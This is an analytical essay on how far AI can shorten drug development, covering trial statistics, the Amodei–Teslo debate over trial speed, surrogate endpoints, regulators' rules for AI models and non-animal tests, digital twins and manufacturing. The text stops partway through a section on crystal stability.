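IQVIA says average development times grew longer in 2025, but this average is a poor measure of AI's effect. IntuitionLabs reports that AI-discovered molecules made up only 67 of the 6,147 drugs in clinical development in the 2024 analysis, or about 1%. Even if each had taken half the usual time, the industry average would barely have changed.

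### How many more trials it would take

The Phase 2 record is still too small to detect a moderate improvement. If AI raised the true success rate from 29% to 40%, then by a standard calculation researchers would need about 140 completed Phase 2 programmes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Haque and colleagues counted eight completed programmes. Even if all 60 drugs that had completed Phase 1 went on to complete Phase 2, the total would be less than half the number needed.

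If AI doubled the Phase 2 success rate to around 60%, about 18 completed programmes would probably be enough to detect the improvement. Results from that many could be available within a few years, whereas evidence of a smaller benefit may not come until the 2030s.

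## Why a better drug still needs a long trial

If AI made drugs more likely to work, companies would run fewer trials that fail, but the successful trials might not finish any sooner. In February 2026, Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Ruxandra Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that better drugs alone would not speed trials up.

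Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials faster and more numerous, criticises Amodei for predicting that trials will take one year. In the transcript, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, supposes a year, but the figure is not far from Amodei's own view. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei mentions delays of about a year per drug, from start to finish, and considers them compatible with radical progress in medicine within 5 to 10 years.

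### Chance of success, speed and strength

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects, so researchers need many patients to tell whether it is worth taking. When a drug works very well, researchers can show it with a smaller trial, and regulators find the decision easier. He cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months and which he thinks could have been ready in about two.

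Teslo thinks this view confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Staff still have to find patients, ship the drug to hospitals, satisfy regulators and wait for the outcome. The company's confidence in the drug doesn't speed up any of these steps.

Teslo is right about confidence, but Amodei's argument depends more on how strongly a drug works. A company that was almost certain its drug prevented one heart attack in ten would still need an enormous trial to prove it. A drug that prevented nine in ten would need only a small trial, even if everybody had expected it to fail. So predictors would shorten trials if they found stronger drugs, but probably not if they only found drugs that were more likely to work.

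Occasionally, a drug is so nearly certain to work that it doesn't need an efficacy trial. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) gives the example of biosimilars, near-copies of existing biological drugs. Comparing a biosimilar with the original in the laboratory can leave so little doubt that a trial would add almost no information. But most of the doubt remains for a drug aimed at a target that nobody has tested in people.

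### Where ten years of trials go

According to Applied Clinical Trials, clinical development took ten years in 2025, the same as at the 2022 peak, so the recent figures show no clear trend. Over the past decade, however, trial timelines have grown by more than a third, according to a brief Bain & Company wrote with OpenAI.

The time divides roughly as follows:

| Part of the process | Typical length | Would a stronger drug shorten it? |
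|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | 30 days for FDA review, after months of preparation | No |
| Setting up hospitals | Often months | No |
| Recruiting patients | About 16 months per trial | Only if the trial needs fewer patients |
| Treatment and follow-up | Weeks to five years | Often, down to a minimum for safety |
| Writing the report | About nine weeks | No |
| Gaps between trials | About 20 months in total | Perhaps, if clear results speed up decisions |

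According to an IQVIA announcement on Business Wire, the gaps came to 17 months in 2024, down from 32 in 2022. Adding the three-month increase in 2025 gives 20 months. If companies eliminated the gaps, ten years would shrink to about 8.3, a 1.2x speed-up.

At least part of the recent increase in average recruitment time comes from a change in the mix of trials, so recruitment has not necessarily become harder. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) attributes the increase largely to the volume of cancer trials. The IQVIA Institute found that cancer trials recruited faster in 2025 but made up a larger share of the trials that finished recruiting.

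### How many events a trial needs

Many large trials count events, such as heart attacks, fractures or deaths, and compare the number in patients who take the drug with the number in a control group. Patients who stay well provide little information about whether the drug prevents the event, so the length of the trial depends on how quickly events accumulate. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

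events needed = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the rate of events with the drug divided by the rate without it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false positive, and the 1.28 to a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. The numerator is about 42. A drug that cuts the risk by 30% has a hazard ratio of 0.7. The logarithm of 0.7 is −0.357, and its square is 0.127, so the trial needs 42 ÷ 0.127, or about 330, events.

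Suppose 10,000 patients join on the same day, half of them take the drug, and 2% of the controls have an event each year. With a 30% reduction, the trial would record about 100 events a year among the controls and 70 among the treated patients, so 330 events would take about 1.9 years. The same calculation for other drugs gives:

| Reduction in risk | Events needed | Time to reach them |
|---|---|---|
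| 20% | About 840 | 4.7 years |
| 30% | About 330 | 1.9 years |
| 50% | About 88 | 0.6 years |
| 90% | About 8 | 4 weeks |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the formula becomes unreliable with so few events. Still, Amodei is right that strong drugs can shorten this part of a trial.

In practice, patients don't all join on the same day. If they join at a steady rate over 16 months, the trial of the 30% drug would take about 2.6 years from when the first patient joins, and the trial of the 50% drug about 15 months. The stronger drug would then make the trial about twice as fast, not three times. Its trial would also reach 88 events shortly before recruitment ended, so the company could have planned a slightly smaller trial.

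The calculation also depends on what the control group receives. Once a good treatment exists, giving patients a placebo is often unethical. Suppose the existing treatment halves the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, and a new drug would reduce it to 0.7%. Against a placebo, the new drug would cut the risk by 65%, and a trial of 10,000 patients would need only about three and a half months of follow-up. Against the existing treatment, it would cut the risk by 30%, and because events would be rarer, a trial of the same size would need nearly four years. Each good drug makes the next one's benefit harder to prove, which partly offsets any gain from better design.

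### The minimum time for safety

A drug's benefit can become clear before anyone knows much about its side effects. ICH E1, an international guideline from 1994, covers drugs for long-term use in conditions that are not life-threatening. Regulators following it expect about 1,500 people to have taken the drug in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year.

If none of 100 patients has a particular side effect within a year, its true rate is probably below 3%, but a side effect that affects 1 in 200 could easily go unseen. A company can collect some of this safety evidence by keeping Phase 2 patients on the drug while it prepares Phase 3.

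In the example above, the trial of the 50% drug would meet the one-year requirement anyway, since hundreds of its first patients would have taken the drug for a year by the time it ended. The trial of the 90% drug would have its events about five months after the first patient joined, but the company would then have to wait at least another seven months for the required safety data, unless an earlier trial had supplied them.

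The large trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine began in late July 2020. By early November, it had recorded enough infections to show that the vaccine was more than 90% effective, but the FDA also wanted half of the participants to have at least two months of follow-up after their second dose. The companies reached that point later in November and then applied for authorisation.

A drug given to healthy 60-year-olds to prevent dementia at 80 will show no benefit for years, however good it is. A reader replying to Teslo on Asimov Press argues that nobody would insist on a 15-year cycle of studies if a drug for a chronic disease left every patient perfectly healthy within months. That is plausible, but only for a disease that patients already have, because doctors can see them recover.

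### Osteoporosis

Trials of drugs for osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, are slow even though researchers can predict well which drugs will work. According to Teslo, rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and a drug's effect in these rats is a good guide to its effect in people. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in 83.7% of Phase 3 trials, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. It would be a great achievement if AI produced a model this good for every disease.

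Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, companies have typically had to enrol 10,000 to 16,000 patients and follow them for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Fractures are fairly rare even in people at high risk, and they depend on falls and age as well as bone strength. New drugs also have to compete with existing treatments, so the calculation above gives a similar trial length.

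Teslo blames the cost of these trials for the lack of investment. Cost probably explains much of it, but the market was also unattractive. Existing drugs already reduce the risk of spinal fractures by 50–75%, and their use has halved since 2008 because patients fear very rare side effects.

There is better evidence that long trials deter investment in cancer research. Teslo cites a 2015 study by the economists Budish, Roin and Williams, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending than solid tumours. About 92% of FDA approvals in blood cancers rely on surrogate endpoints, against about half for solid tumours. The economists attribute the difference in spending to patents, which companies usually file before trials begin, so each year of testing removes a year of protected sales. They estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise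 investment by 7–23%.

The 112% probably overstates the effect of short trials, because blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways too. For example, doctors can sample them with a needle, which makes research easier. Even the low estimate of 7% per year would matter for a disease where trials could become several years shorter. If AI produces many more drug candidates while trials stay slow, companies will probably concentrate on diseases where trials give quick results, and neglect ageing and prevention.

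### Replacing fractures with a bone scan

On 19 December 2025, the FDA accepted hip bone density as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis drugs in women after menopause. Companies can now measure density with a scan instead of waiting for fractures, so the huge trials that Teslo describes reflect the earlier requirement. Trials can be much smaller because each patient provides more information: bone density changes in almost every patient, whereas only a few break a bone.

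Osteoporosis trials that use bone density as their endpoint will still take years. AuntMinnie's *FDA green-lights bone scan measurements in osteoporosis trials* reports that researchers will measure the change in density after 24 months, so the new endpoint may cut follow-up to two years, from between three and five. Setting up hospitals and recruiting patients will take additional time.

It took 12 years to get bone density accepted as a surrogate endpoint for fractures. The Institute for Progress's *Proxy Praxis* reports that it is the only surrogate endpoint to have completed the FDA's formal qualification programme, and that the agency still mostly negotiates endpoints case by case. Teslo attributes the delay mainly to data scattered across companies, weak funding for work that every competitor could use, and a slow, opaque approval process, rather than to difficulty establishing the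 scientific link between bone density and fractures.

AI could help find new surrogates by searching for early markers that predict later illness. But researchers also have to show that a drug's effect on the marker predicts its effect on patients, which requires finished trials that measured both. The University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development* reports that the bone density project analysed 52 randomised trials. Hardly any such trials exist for ageing, so validating the first surrogate there might require a generation of long studies.

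Surrogates can also mislead. In a four-year trial published in 1990, sodium fluoride raised the density of women's spines by about 35% but did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and other fractures became more common. The new bone was probably weaker. Old markers are most likely to mislead when a drug works in a new way, and AI companies hope to find such drugs.

### Trials that validate and trials that learn

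Teslo also distinguishes trials run to validate a drug from trials run mainly to learn about it. Phase 3 trials are mostly for validation. Early trials are small and quick, and researchers can use the results to redesign the treatment.

Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* uses CAR-T therapy as its main example. Doctors take immune cells called T cells from a patient, add a gene that makes them recognise the cancer, and put them back. The first versions, which reached patients in the mid-2000s, killed cancer cells very well in the laboratory but had no lasting effect in people. Researchers then ran trials, usually with fewer than ten patients, and tracked the cells by measuring their DNA in the blood. The cells recognised the cancer but soon disappeared.

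Immunologists already knew that T cells need a second signal to stay active, but the first CAR-T cells supplied only one, so researchers added the other. In a study published in 2011, the new cells multiplied more than a thousandfold in the body and persisted for months, which surprised even their designers. In 2017 the FDA approved the first CAR-T therapy, for children and young adults with a form of leukaemia that had resisted treatment or returned. Their five-year survival rose from 10–20% to about 55–60%.

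A good AI system might have suggested the second signal earlier, because the biology was already in textbooks, and that would have saved at least one round of trials. But nobody could have predicted from textbooks how well the cells would persist in patients, and Teslo argues that AI will stay weak at such predictions until it has much more data from people. If so, faster early trials would provide some of that data and so improve AI's predictions as well as the drugs.

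### Permission to start

Early trials are also where governments are making the most changes. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. In the US, companies typically need both an ethics review and an application to the FDA. Teslo reports that Australian hospitals can start giving patients a trial drug about twice as fast as US hospitals, but the evidence is weak because it comes from informal interviews with industry leaders.

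The FDA's formal review of an application to begin human trials takes 30 days, so most of any time saved must come from other steps. The FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) says that companies submit more data than they need to, because the requirements are unclear and they fear the agency will halt the trial. Ethics review, hospital contracts and recruitment then add delays. Phase 1 takes up to two years in the US, compared with nine months in China. Matching China would save up to 15 months, or about an eighth of a ten-year programme.

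The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that clearer rules on manufacturing data could save companies 6 to 12 months before the first trial. Wu's *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (2026) describes a pilot the agency launched in September 2026, in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications. Neither effort depends on better prediction, and it is too early for measured results from either.

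### Adaptive and platform trials

In an adaptive trial, researchers look at the data partway through and can stop the trial, drop a dose or change the number of patients, following rules they set in advance. Setting these rules early saves time because changing an ordinary trial is slow. Owl Posting estimates that excluding one group of patients from a planned Phase 3 trial could cost $150,000 to $300,000 and delay it by at least three to six months, because the company has to notify every regulator involved and get new approval from the ethics boards.

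Interim looks become more useful as drugs improve, because they let a company end a trial early if the drug is strong, without knowing in advance that it is. Suppose researchers plan a trial for a 30% reduction in risk and 330 events, and check the results after 165. Under a common stopping rule, the trial would have about a 95% chance of stopping at that point if the drug halved the risk, and about a 31% chance if it cut the risk by 30% as planned.

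Platform trials test several drugs at once against a shared control group, and researchers can add or drop drugs during the trial. The best-known example is RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, and on 16 June the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. That month they also found that hydroxychloroquine and lopinavir–ritonavir did not.

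Dexamethasone had a modest effect in the RECOVERY trial. Within 28 days, 482 of the 2,104 patients who received it had died (22.9%), compared with 1,110 of 4,321 under usual care (25.7%). After adjustment for age, it reduced the death rate by about 17%. By the formula above, detecting an effect of that size takes about 1,200 deaths. In most diseases, a trial would have to run for a very long time to record that many, but RECOVERY had almost 1,600 within three months.

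This counts against Amodei's explanation, since the trial of a drug with a modest effect produced a result faster than most trials of drugs with strong effects. The trial was fast because hospitals were full of eligible patients, about a quarter of the control group died within four weeks, and the organisers kept the paperwork short. The pandemic also sped up the vaccine trial by quickly supplying volunteers and infections. Platform trials would shorten set-up and recruitment for other diseases too, but they can't make fractures or dementia happen sooner. Whether health systems build platform trials depends mainly on policy and funding.

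### AI in the running of trials

AI can also speed up the work around a trial, whatever the quality of the drug. Amodei said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that a clinical study report normally takes about nine weeks, but that Claude wrote one in five minutes and a person then spent a few days checking it. Saving eight weeks on each of three trials would shorten a ten-year programme by about 5%, if the programme were waiting only for the report each time.

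The start-up Formation Bio claims much larger savings, of up to 50% of a trial's time, from using AI for recruitment, regulatory filings and similar tasks (Perrigo, 2026, *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma*). But using AI for these tasks doesn't shorten the period in which patients take the drug. In a trial with three years of treatment and one year of administrative work, removing all the administrative work would save only 25% of the time.

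Independent measurements are rare. In a randomised study at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham, published in 2025, staff who used a language model to search about 2,200 patients' records enrolled 35 of them in a heart failure trial. Staff who searched a similar number by hand enrolled 19, but these numbers are small and come from one hospital group.

Doubling the recruitment rate would help some trials much more than others. In the earlier example with 10,000 patients, it would cut recruitment from 16 months to 8 but bring the result forward by only 4 months, because patients who join early already contribute events while others are being recruited. A psoriasis trial that recruits for 16 months and then follows the last patient for 16 weeks would shrink from about 20 months to 12.

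Drug companies have been slow to adopt these tools. Bain & Company found that only 28% of AI pilots reach routine use, and that 13% of companies are testing AI for trial design. The FDA has proposed a pilot of AI in early trials. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics have asked the agency to set specific metrics and goals, which would help with the shortage of measurements.

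Faster discovery could also cancel out some of the gains, because more drug candidates would compete for the same trial staff and patients. More than half of trial sites already report being short of capacity, according to Bain & Company. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei predicted that the approval pipeline would "get jammed up" by AI-discovered drugs, and called for reform. He wants lighter requirements for drugs with clear, large benefits, while Teslo puts more weight on making all trials easier to run. Teslo's approach would help even if most new drugs are only slightly better than the old ones.

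## When regulators accept a computed result

A prediction can also shorten drug development by replacing a test. Regulators already allow this for some questions about safety, dosing and manufacturing. They almost never allow it for the question of whether a new drug works, which takes the longest to answer.

Before a regulator relies on a model's output, the developer has to state the context of use, show that the model is accurate for that use, and consider what would happen if it were wrong. A model that predicts liver damage well may be useless for predicting heart problems, so a good general record is weak evidence that a model is accurate for a particular use.

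One well-established case concerns drug impurities, which are traces of other chemicals left over from making a drug. Under ICH M7, an international guideline from 2014, a company can use software to check whether an impurity is likely to damage DNA. It must run two kinds of model, one built on experts' rules and one on statistics from past tests. If neither predicts damage, regulators accept the result without a laboratory test. The question is narrow, and decades of tests on bacteria provide data for checking the models. Patients also receive only tiny amounts of the impurity, which limits the harm from a mistake.

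### The FDA's seven steps for AI

The FDA proposed a general procedure in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). Suppose a company has an AI model that predicts liver damage from a molecule's structure, and wants to use it to skip a 90-day study in rats. The seven steps would look roughly like this:

1. Define the question. Can patients take this drug for three months without serious liver damage?
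2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence the company will submit alongside the prediction.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible, covering its design, its training data and how the company will test it.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Write up the results, including any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

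The third step determines how demanding the others are. DiMe, a digital medicine society, explains that the risk combines the model's influence, meaning how much of the evidence comes from it, with the consequences of a wrong decision. If the prediction were the only evidence about the liver, its influence would be high, and an error could lead to liver failure. The company could reduce the influence by also testing the drug on human liver cells and taking frequent blood samples in the first trial, but the model would then save less work. In general, a model needs more evidence to support it when it replaces more testing.

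The FDA also wants the training data to be relevant and reliable, which could be a problem for drugs that work in new ways.

The procedure does not apply to drug discovery, or to tasks such as drafting a regulatory submission, as long as they don't affect patient safety or the reliability of a study. So a company doesn't need the FDA's approval to choose a molecule with AlphaFold, and most of the narrow predictors described so far fall outside the procedure. A drug must still pass the same tests, however good the model used to choose it.

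The US health department's guidance database still lists the FDA's document as a draft, nearly two years after its release. Drafts aren't binding, but Davies (2026) writes in *The FDA* that companies will be expected to apply the framework anyway. It is hard to predict when a final version will appear. Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reports that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now leads the agency's AI work. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, is leaving too, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

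### Animal tests in US law

For decades, US law called for animal tests before a drug's first human trial. In December 2022, Congress passed the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which changed the requirement to "nonclinical tests", including cell tests, organ chips and computer models as well as animal studies. The Act did not order the FDA to rewrite its regulations, which continued to refer to animal studies. *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026), from a campaign group, criticizes this.

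In April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for reducing animal testing, starting with monoclonal antibodies, which are identical copies of one antibody. Animals are often a poor guide to their effects, because an antibody made for a human protein may bind differently to the animal version. In a 2006 trial, the antibody TGN1412 caused organ failure in all six healthy volunteers who received it, although monkeys had tolerated about 500 times the dose. Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) cites the FDA's estimate that a typical antibody programme uses 144 primates, at up to $50,000 each. The primates for one programme could therefore cost up to $7.2 million.

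Several draft guidance documents followed:

- In December 2025, the FDA proposed that some antibodies would not need animal studies of three months or longer, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Animal Tests for Life-Saving Antibody Drugs* (2025).
- In March 2026, it proposed general advice on validating new approach methodologies. As Nexithon Technologies summarises it, a developer has to state the context of use, explain why the method is relevant to human biology, and show that it gives stable, reproducible results.
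- In June 2026, it proposed less animal testing for some cancer drugs, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Draft Aims to Slash Animal Tests for New Cancer Drugs* (2026).

The March draft also covers methods that add evidence without replacing an animal test. RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives* gives the example of using human cells to study a toxic effect that animals don't show.

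On 21 September 2026, the FDA issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" and "animal studies" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests" and "nonclinical studies". Medmarc's *FDA Moves Decisively on Alternatives to Animal Testing* (2026) explains that this is a direct final rule, which the FDA adopts first and withdraws if anyone makes a significant objection. Comments are open until 7 December 2026, and the rule can take effect on 4 February 2027 at the earliest.

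The rule changes the wording of the regulations, but the FDA (2026) states that it neither changes the standards of evidence nor bans animal studies. The law has allowed data from human cells since 2022, and a database the FDA launched alongside the rule gives 25 examples of non-animal methods from its past reviews. Nexithon Technologies therefore seems to overstate the importance of the new wording when it says that companies previously had to argue that such data counted at all. The new wording might reassure cautious companies, but I expect it to have little effect on timelines.

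Congress may make the change harder to reverse. The Senate passed an FDA Modernization Act 3.0 in December 2025, and the House passed a different version in July 2026. The House's *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026) would require the FDA to update its regulations within a year, but the two chambers still have to agree on one text.

If regulators dropped a three-month animal study and the company saved six months, including preparation and analysis, a 14.5-year programme would shrink by only about 3%. A non-animal test that better predicted harm in people could be worth much more, because fewer drugs would fail in expensive trials.

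### A liver chip and 27 drugs

An organ chip is a small device in which human cells grow in narrow channels with fluid flowing past them. The cells behave more like those in a real organ than cells in an ordinary dish do. The US company Emulate tested its liver chip on 27 drugs whose effects on human livers were already known. It reports that the chip flagged 87% of the toxic drugs (its sensitivity) and none of the safe ones (a specificity of 100%).

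Suppose a company uses the chip to test 1,000 candidates, of which 100 would damage patients' livers. At the reported figures, the chip would catch 87 of the toxic candidates and miss 13. All 900 safe ones would pass, so the share of toxic candidates would fall from 10% before the test to 1.4% among those that passed.

However, 27 drugs are too few to establish the figures precisely. With at most 27 toxic drugs, only 13 out of 15 and 20 out of 23 round to 87%. If the results cover all 27 drugs, the other 12 or 4 were safe. The 95% confidence intervals are:

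| Toxic and safe drugs tested | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 toxic, 12 safe | 60–98% | 74–100% |
| 23 toxic, 4 safe | 66–97% | 40–100% |

The next table compares the reported figures with the low ends of both ranges in the first row, for the same 1,000 candidates:

| | Reported figures | Low end of both ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic candidates missed | 13 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Safe candidates rejected | 0 of 900 | 234 of 900 |
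| Toxic share of those that pass | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Safe share of those rejected | 0% | 80% |

The second column is pessimistic, because both figures are unlikely to be that low. But it shows how much a few more errors would matter. If the chip wrongly rejected a quarter of safe drugs, four out of five of its rejections would be mistakes, because most candidates are safe. To be confident that specificity is above 95%, Emulate would need to test about 72 safe drugs without a false alarm.

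The chip might also do worse on new molecules than on known drugs. A company that replaced a whole animal study with the chip would learn nothing about a drug's effects on the kidneys, heart or brain.

### How a method becomes qualified

A company can propose a non-animal method as part of a single drug application, and the FDA will judge it for that drug. Or the method's developer can ask the FDA to qualify it. If the FDA does, any company can use the method for the stated purpose without proving its value again.

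To qualify a method, the developer submits a letter of intent, then a plan for gathering the evidence, and finally a full package of results. SelectScience's *Axion seizure assay enters FDA ISTAND* describes a method at the first stage, a test that uses human stem cells to predict whether drugs cause seizures. Emulate submitted the full package for its liver chip on 9 September 2026, and the FDA had not accepted the results by mid-October. The chip took nearly four years to reach the last stage after the promising 27-drug study came out in 2022.

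Emulate's package includes data from three laboratories, cells from three donors and repeat studies months apart. This is good evidence that the chip gives consistent results but weaker evidence that they are accurate, since a test can be wrong in the same way every time.

AI models can go through qualification too. Absentia Labs (2026) announced in July that the FDA had accepted its digital liver model into the programme, which lets the company start making its case but doesn't mean the model works. Another AI tool, AIM-NASH, scores liver biopsies in trials for a form of fatty liver disease. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a favourable opinion on it in March 2025, and the FDA qualified it that December. AIM-NASH makes the scoring more consistent, but patients still have to take the drug and have the biopsies.

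So far, non-animal methods have made the most progress on questions that can be answered by measurements in one type of cell. Nexithon Technologies mentions tests of heart rhythm in human heart cells, and chemical tests for fever-causing contamination that replace injecting rabbits. Animal studies meant to find unexpected effects are much harder to replace.

### Digital twins

In clinical trials, a digital twin is usually a forecast of how one patient would do without the new drug. A model trained on earlier patients' records makes the forecast from the patient's age, test results and symptoms at the start of the trial. Companies already mention digital twins in submissions to the FDA, according to RAPS.

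The most ambitious idea is to give every patient the drug and compare the results with their twins' forecasts. Any error in the forecasts would then look like an effect of the drug. Suppose the model was trained on patients whose memory scores fell by 6 points a year, but today's patients lose only 5 because their general care is better. A drug that does nothing would then appear to slow the decline by 1 point a year.

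Prognostic covariate adjustment avoids this problem by keeping a randomised control group. Statisticians include each patient's forecast in the analysis, much as they already adjust for age. If the forecasts are too pessimistic, they are too pessimistic for both groups, so the error largely cancels out. The forecasts explain some of the differences between patients, which makes the drug's effect easier to see. For outcomes measured on a continuous scale, the approximate saving is:

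patients needed with adjustment = (1 − r²) × patients needed without it

Here r is the correlation between the forecasts and what actually happens. A company can shrink both groups equally or take the whole saving from the control group:

| Correlation | Fewer patients, if both groups shrink equally | Fewer control patients, if the treated group stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 40% |
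| 0.7 | 49% | 66% |

These figures assume that the trial would otherwise make no adjustment. Most trials could already adjust for simple measurements, such as each patient's score on the first day. If that score had a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, a digital twin with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number of patients needed by only a further 11%.

A trial with 25% fewer patients would take about 12 months to recruit instead of 16. If treatment then lasted 18 months, the whole trial would take 30 months instead of 34, which is about 1.13 times as fast. Saving four months is worthwhile, and fewer patients would have to take a placebo, but the treatment period would be no shorter.

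In 2022 the EMA gave a favourable opinion on Unlearn.AI's version of this method for use in Phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes. The method still needs a randomised control group, so the opinion does not cover replacing control patients with simulated ones.

The EMA took a similar wider position to the FDA's in a 2024 paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines. It bases its demands on the risk to patients and on how much a regulatory decision depends on the model. It treats AI in drug discovery as low risk, since a bad prediction mostly costs the developer money. For late trials, it wants companies to freeze the model in advance and does not accept models that keep learning from new data during the trial.

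### Simulated trials

Regulators have sometimes accepted a simulation in place of an experiment. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of software that controls insulin pumps. The simulator has 300 virtual patients whose blood sugar responds to food and insulin, and developers can quickly test their software on all of them. They still have to test the software in people afterwards.

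In 2018 the FDA let simulations replace a human efficacy trial when it approved a new schedule for the cancer drug nivolumab, 480 mg every four weeks instead of 240 mg every two. It based the approval mainly on models of drug levels in the blood and how patients respond to them. Earlier trials had already shown that nivolumab worked and had provided the data for the models, so the simulations only had to predict the effect of a fairly small change.

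A drug for an untested target has no such data. Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi argue in the Petrie-Flom Center article that an algorithm's confidence can't substitute for a trial of such a drug.

### Why predictions don't replace efficacy trials

Even a model far better than any that exists today would be a poor substitute for an efficacy trial. Suppose it correctly classified 90% of the drugs that work and 90% of those that don't. Of 1,000 drugs entering Phase 1, about 67 reach approval at current rates, so assume for simplicity that 67 work. Regulators who relied on the model would approve 60 of them, along with 93 that don't work, so only 39% of the approved drugs would work.

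By comparison, a useless drug has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials at the usual statistical threshold. Regulators sometimes accept one trial with supporting evidence instead, and real trials have other flaws, but their error rate is still far lower than 1 in 10.

Although the same model is much too inaccurate to replace trials, it would be very useful for deciding which drugs to test. If companies ran trials only for the 153 drugs it selected, they would avoid most of the failed trials and raise the success rate from 6.7% to 39%, but they would miss 7 good drugs.

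Showing that the model was this accurate would also be difficult. Measuring 90% accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 drugs with known outcomes. Few diseases have had that many, and the outcomes come from the trials that the model is supposed to replace.

The FDA makes an exception when human efficacy trials would be unethical or impossible. Since 2002, it has been able to approve treatments for threats such as anthrax based on efficacy data from animals and safety data from people. It accepts weaker evidence in these cases because the alternative is to have no approved treatment.

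### Are regulators the bottleneck?

Epstein and Niazi warn that the FDA could become a bottleneck as AI produces more drug candidates, and say it needs to work much faster on AI guidance. They propose that regulators state the uncertainty each major requirement is meant to resolve, and accept a validated model or a smaller study instead if either could resolve it. Niazi develops biological drugs and so has an interest in easier approval, but the principle is sensible.

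Rise for Animals points out that new methods have to be validated, though animal tests never were. TGN1412 shows that this double standard can matter. But campaigners sometimes exaggerate how bad animal tests are. Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the FDA takes new steps away* (2026) says that over 90% of drugs that appear successful in animals fail in human trials. This fits the overall success rate, but many of those drugs failed because they didn't work or because the company ran out of money. The figure also leaves out the dangerous drugs that animal tests kept from patients.

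Epstein and Niazi are among those who worry that speed will replace proof. They expect companies to push for shorter or smaller trials, or sometimes none. They want regulators to check models against outcomes in real patients, not just against other models. They also want reviewers to see the models' training data and known weaknesses, and to keep monitoring drugs after approval. Without such checks, a company could use complicated mathematics to hide weak clinical results.

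Not all companies want to abandon animal tests quickly. RAPS's *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing* reports that drug industry and laboratory animal groups asked the FDA to leave room for choice in its guidance on cancer drugs. Experts in RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* raise international differences as another obstacle. If the FDA accepts a liver chip but another country's regulator still expects an animal study, a company that wants to sell in both places will probably run the study anyway.

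Regulators' reviews are a small part of the delay. Eliminating the 30-day review before human trials and the final review of 6 to 12 months would make a 14.5-year programme only 4 to 8% faster. The FDA is already trying to save some of this time with Elsa, a language model that helps staff write and summarise reports, and Bilodeau reports that the agency also plans to use AI agents in reviews. The evidence that regulators require takes far longer to produce than to review, so accepting evidence that is quicker to produce could save much more time than speeding up the review.

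## From a predicted compound to a manufactured product

A drug company with good trial results still has to make the drug, in the same form every time and in large enough quantities. Materials developers meet this problem sooner, because most predicted crystals exist only as a list of atom positions in a database. In both fields, a prediction of stability or binding leaves four questions open:

| Question | For a new crystal | For a new medicine |
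|---|---|---|
| Can anyone make it? | Ingredients, temperature and heating time that give the predicted structure | A series of reactions, or a cell that produces the protein |
| Can they make it pure, and the same each time? | No leftover ingredients or unwanted crystals | Few impurities and little variation between batches |
| Can they make it cheaply in bulk? | From grams to tonnes | From grams to kilograms or tonnes, and then into pills or syringes |
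| Will anyone accept it? | Tests by the customer or a standards body | Approval of the factory and the process as well as the drug |

Developers mostly have to answer these questions in order, because buyers and regulators want to test the factory-made product, which may differ from the first laboratory sample.

### Why a stable crystal may have no recipe

Crystal predictors usually estimate a compound's energy at absolute zero and compare it with the energy of other compounds containing the same atoms. They count the compound as stable if no combination of the others has a lower energy. *Beyond Structure* (2026) cites a finding that chemists had made only about 2% of more than 50,000 low-energy crystals proposed in this way.

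One problem is that chemists make most inorganic crystals in hot furnaces, where disorder matters as well as energy. At temperature T, the most stable form is the one with the lowest free energy:

free energy = energy − T × entropy

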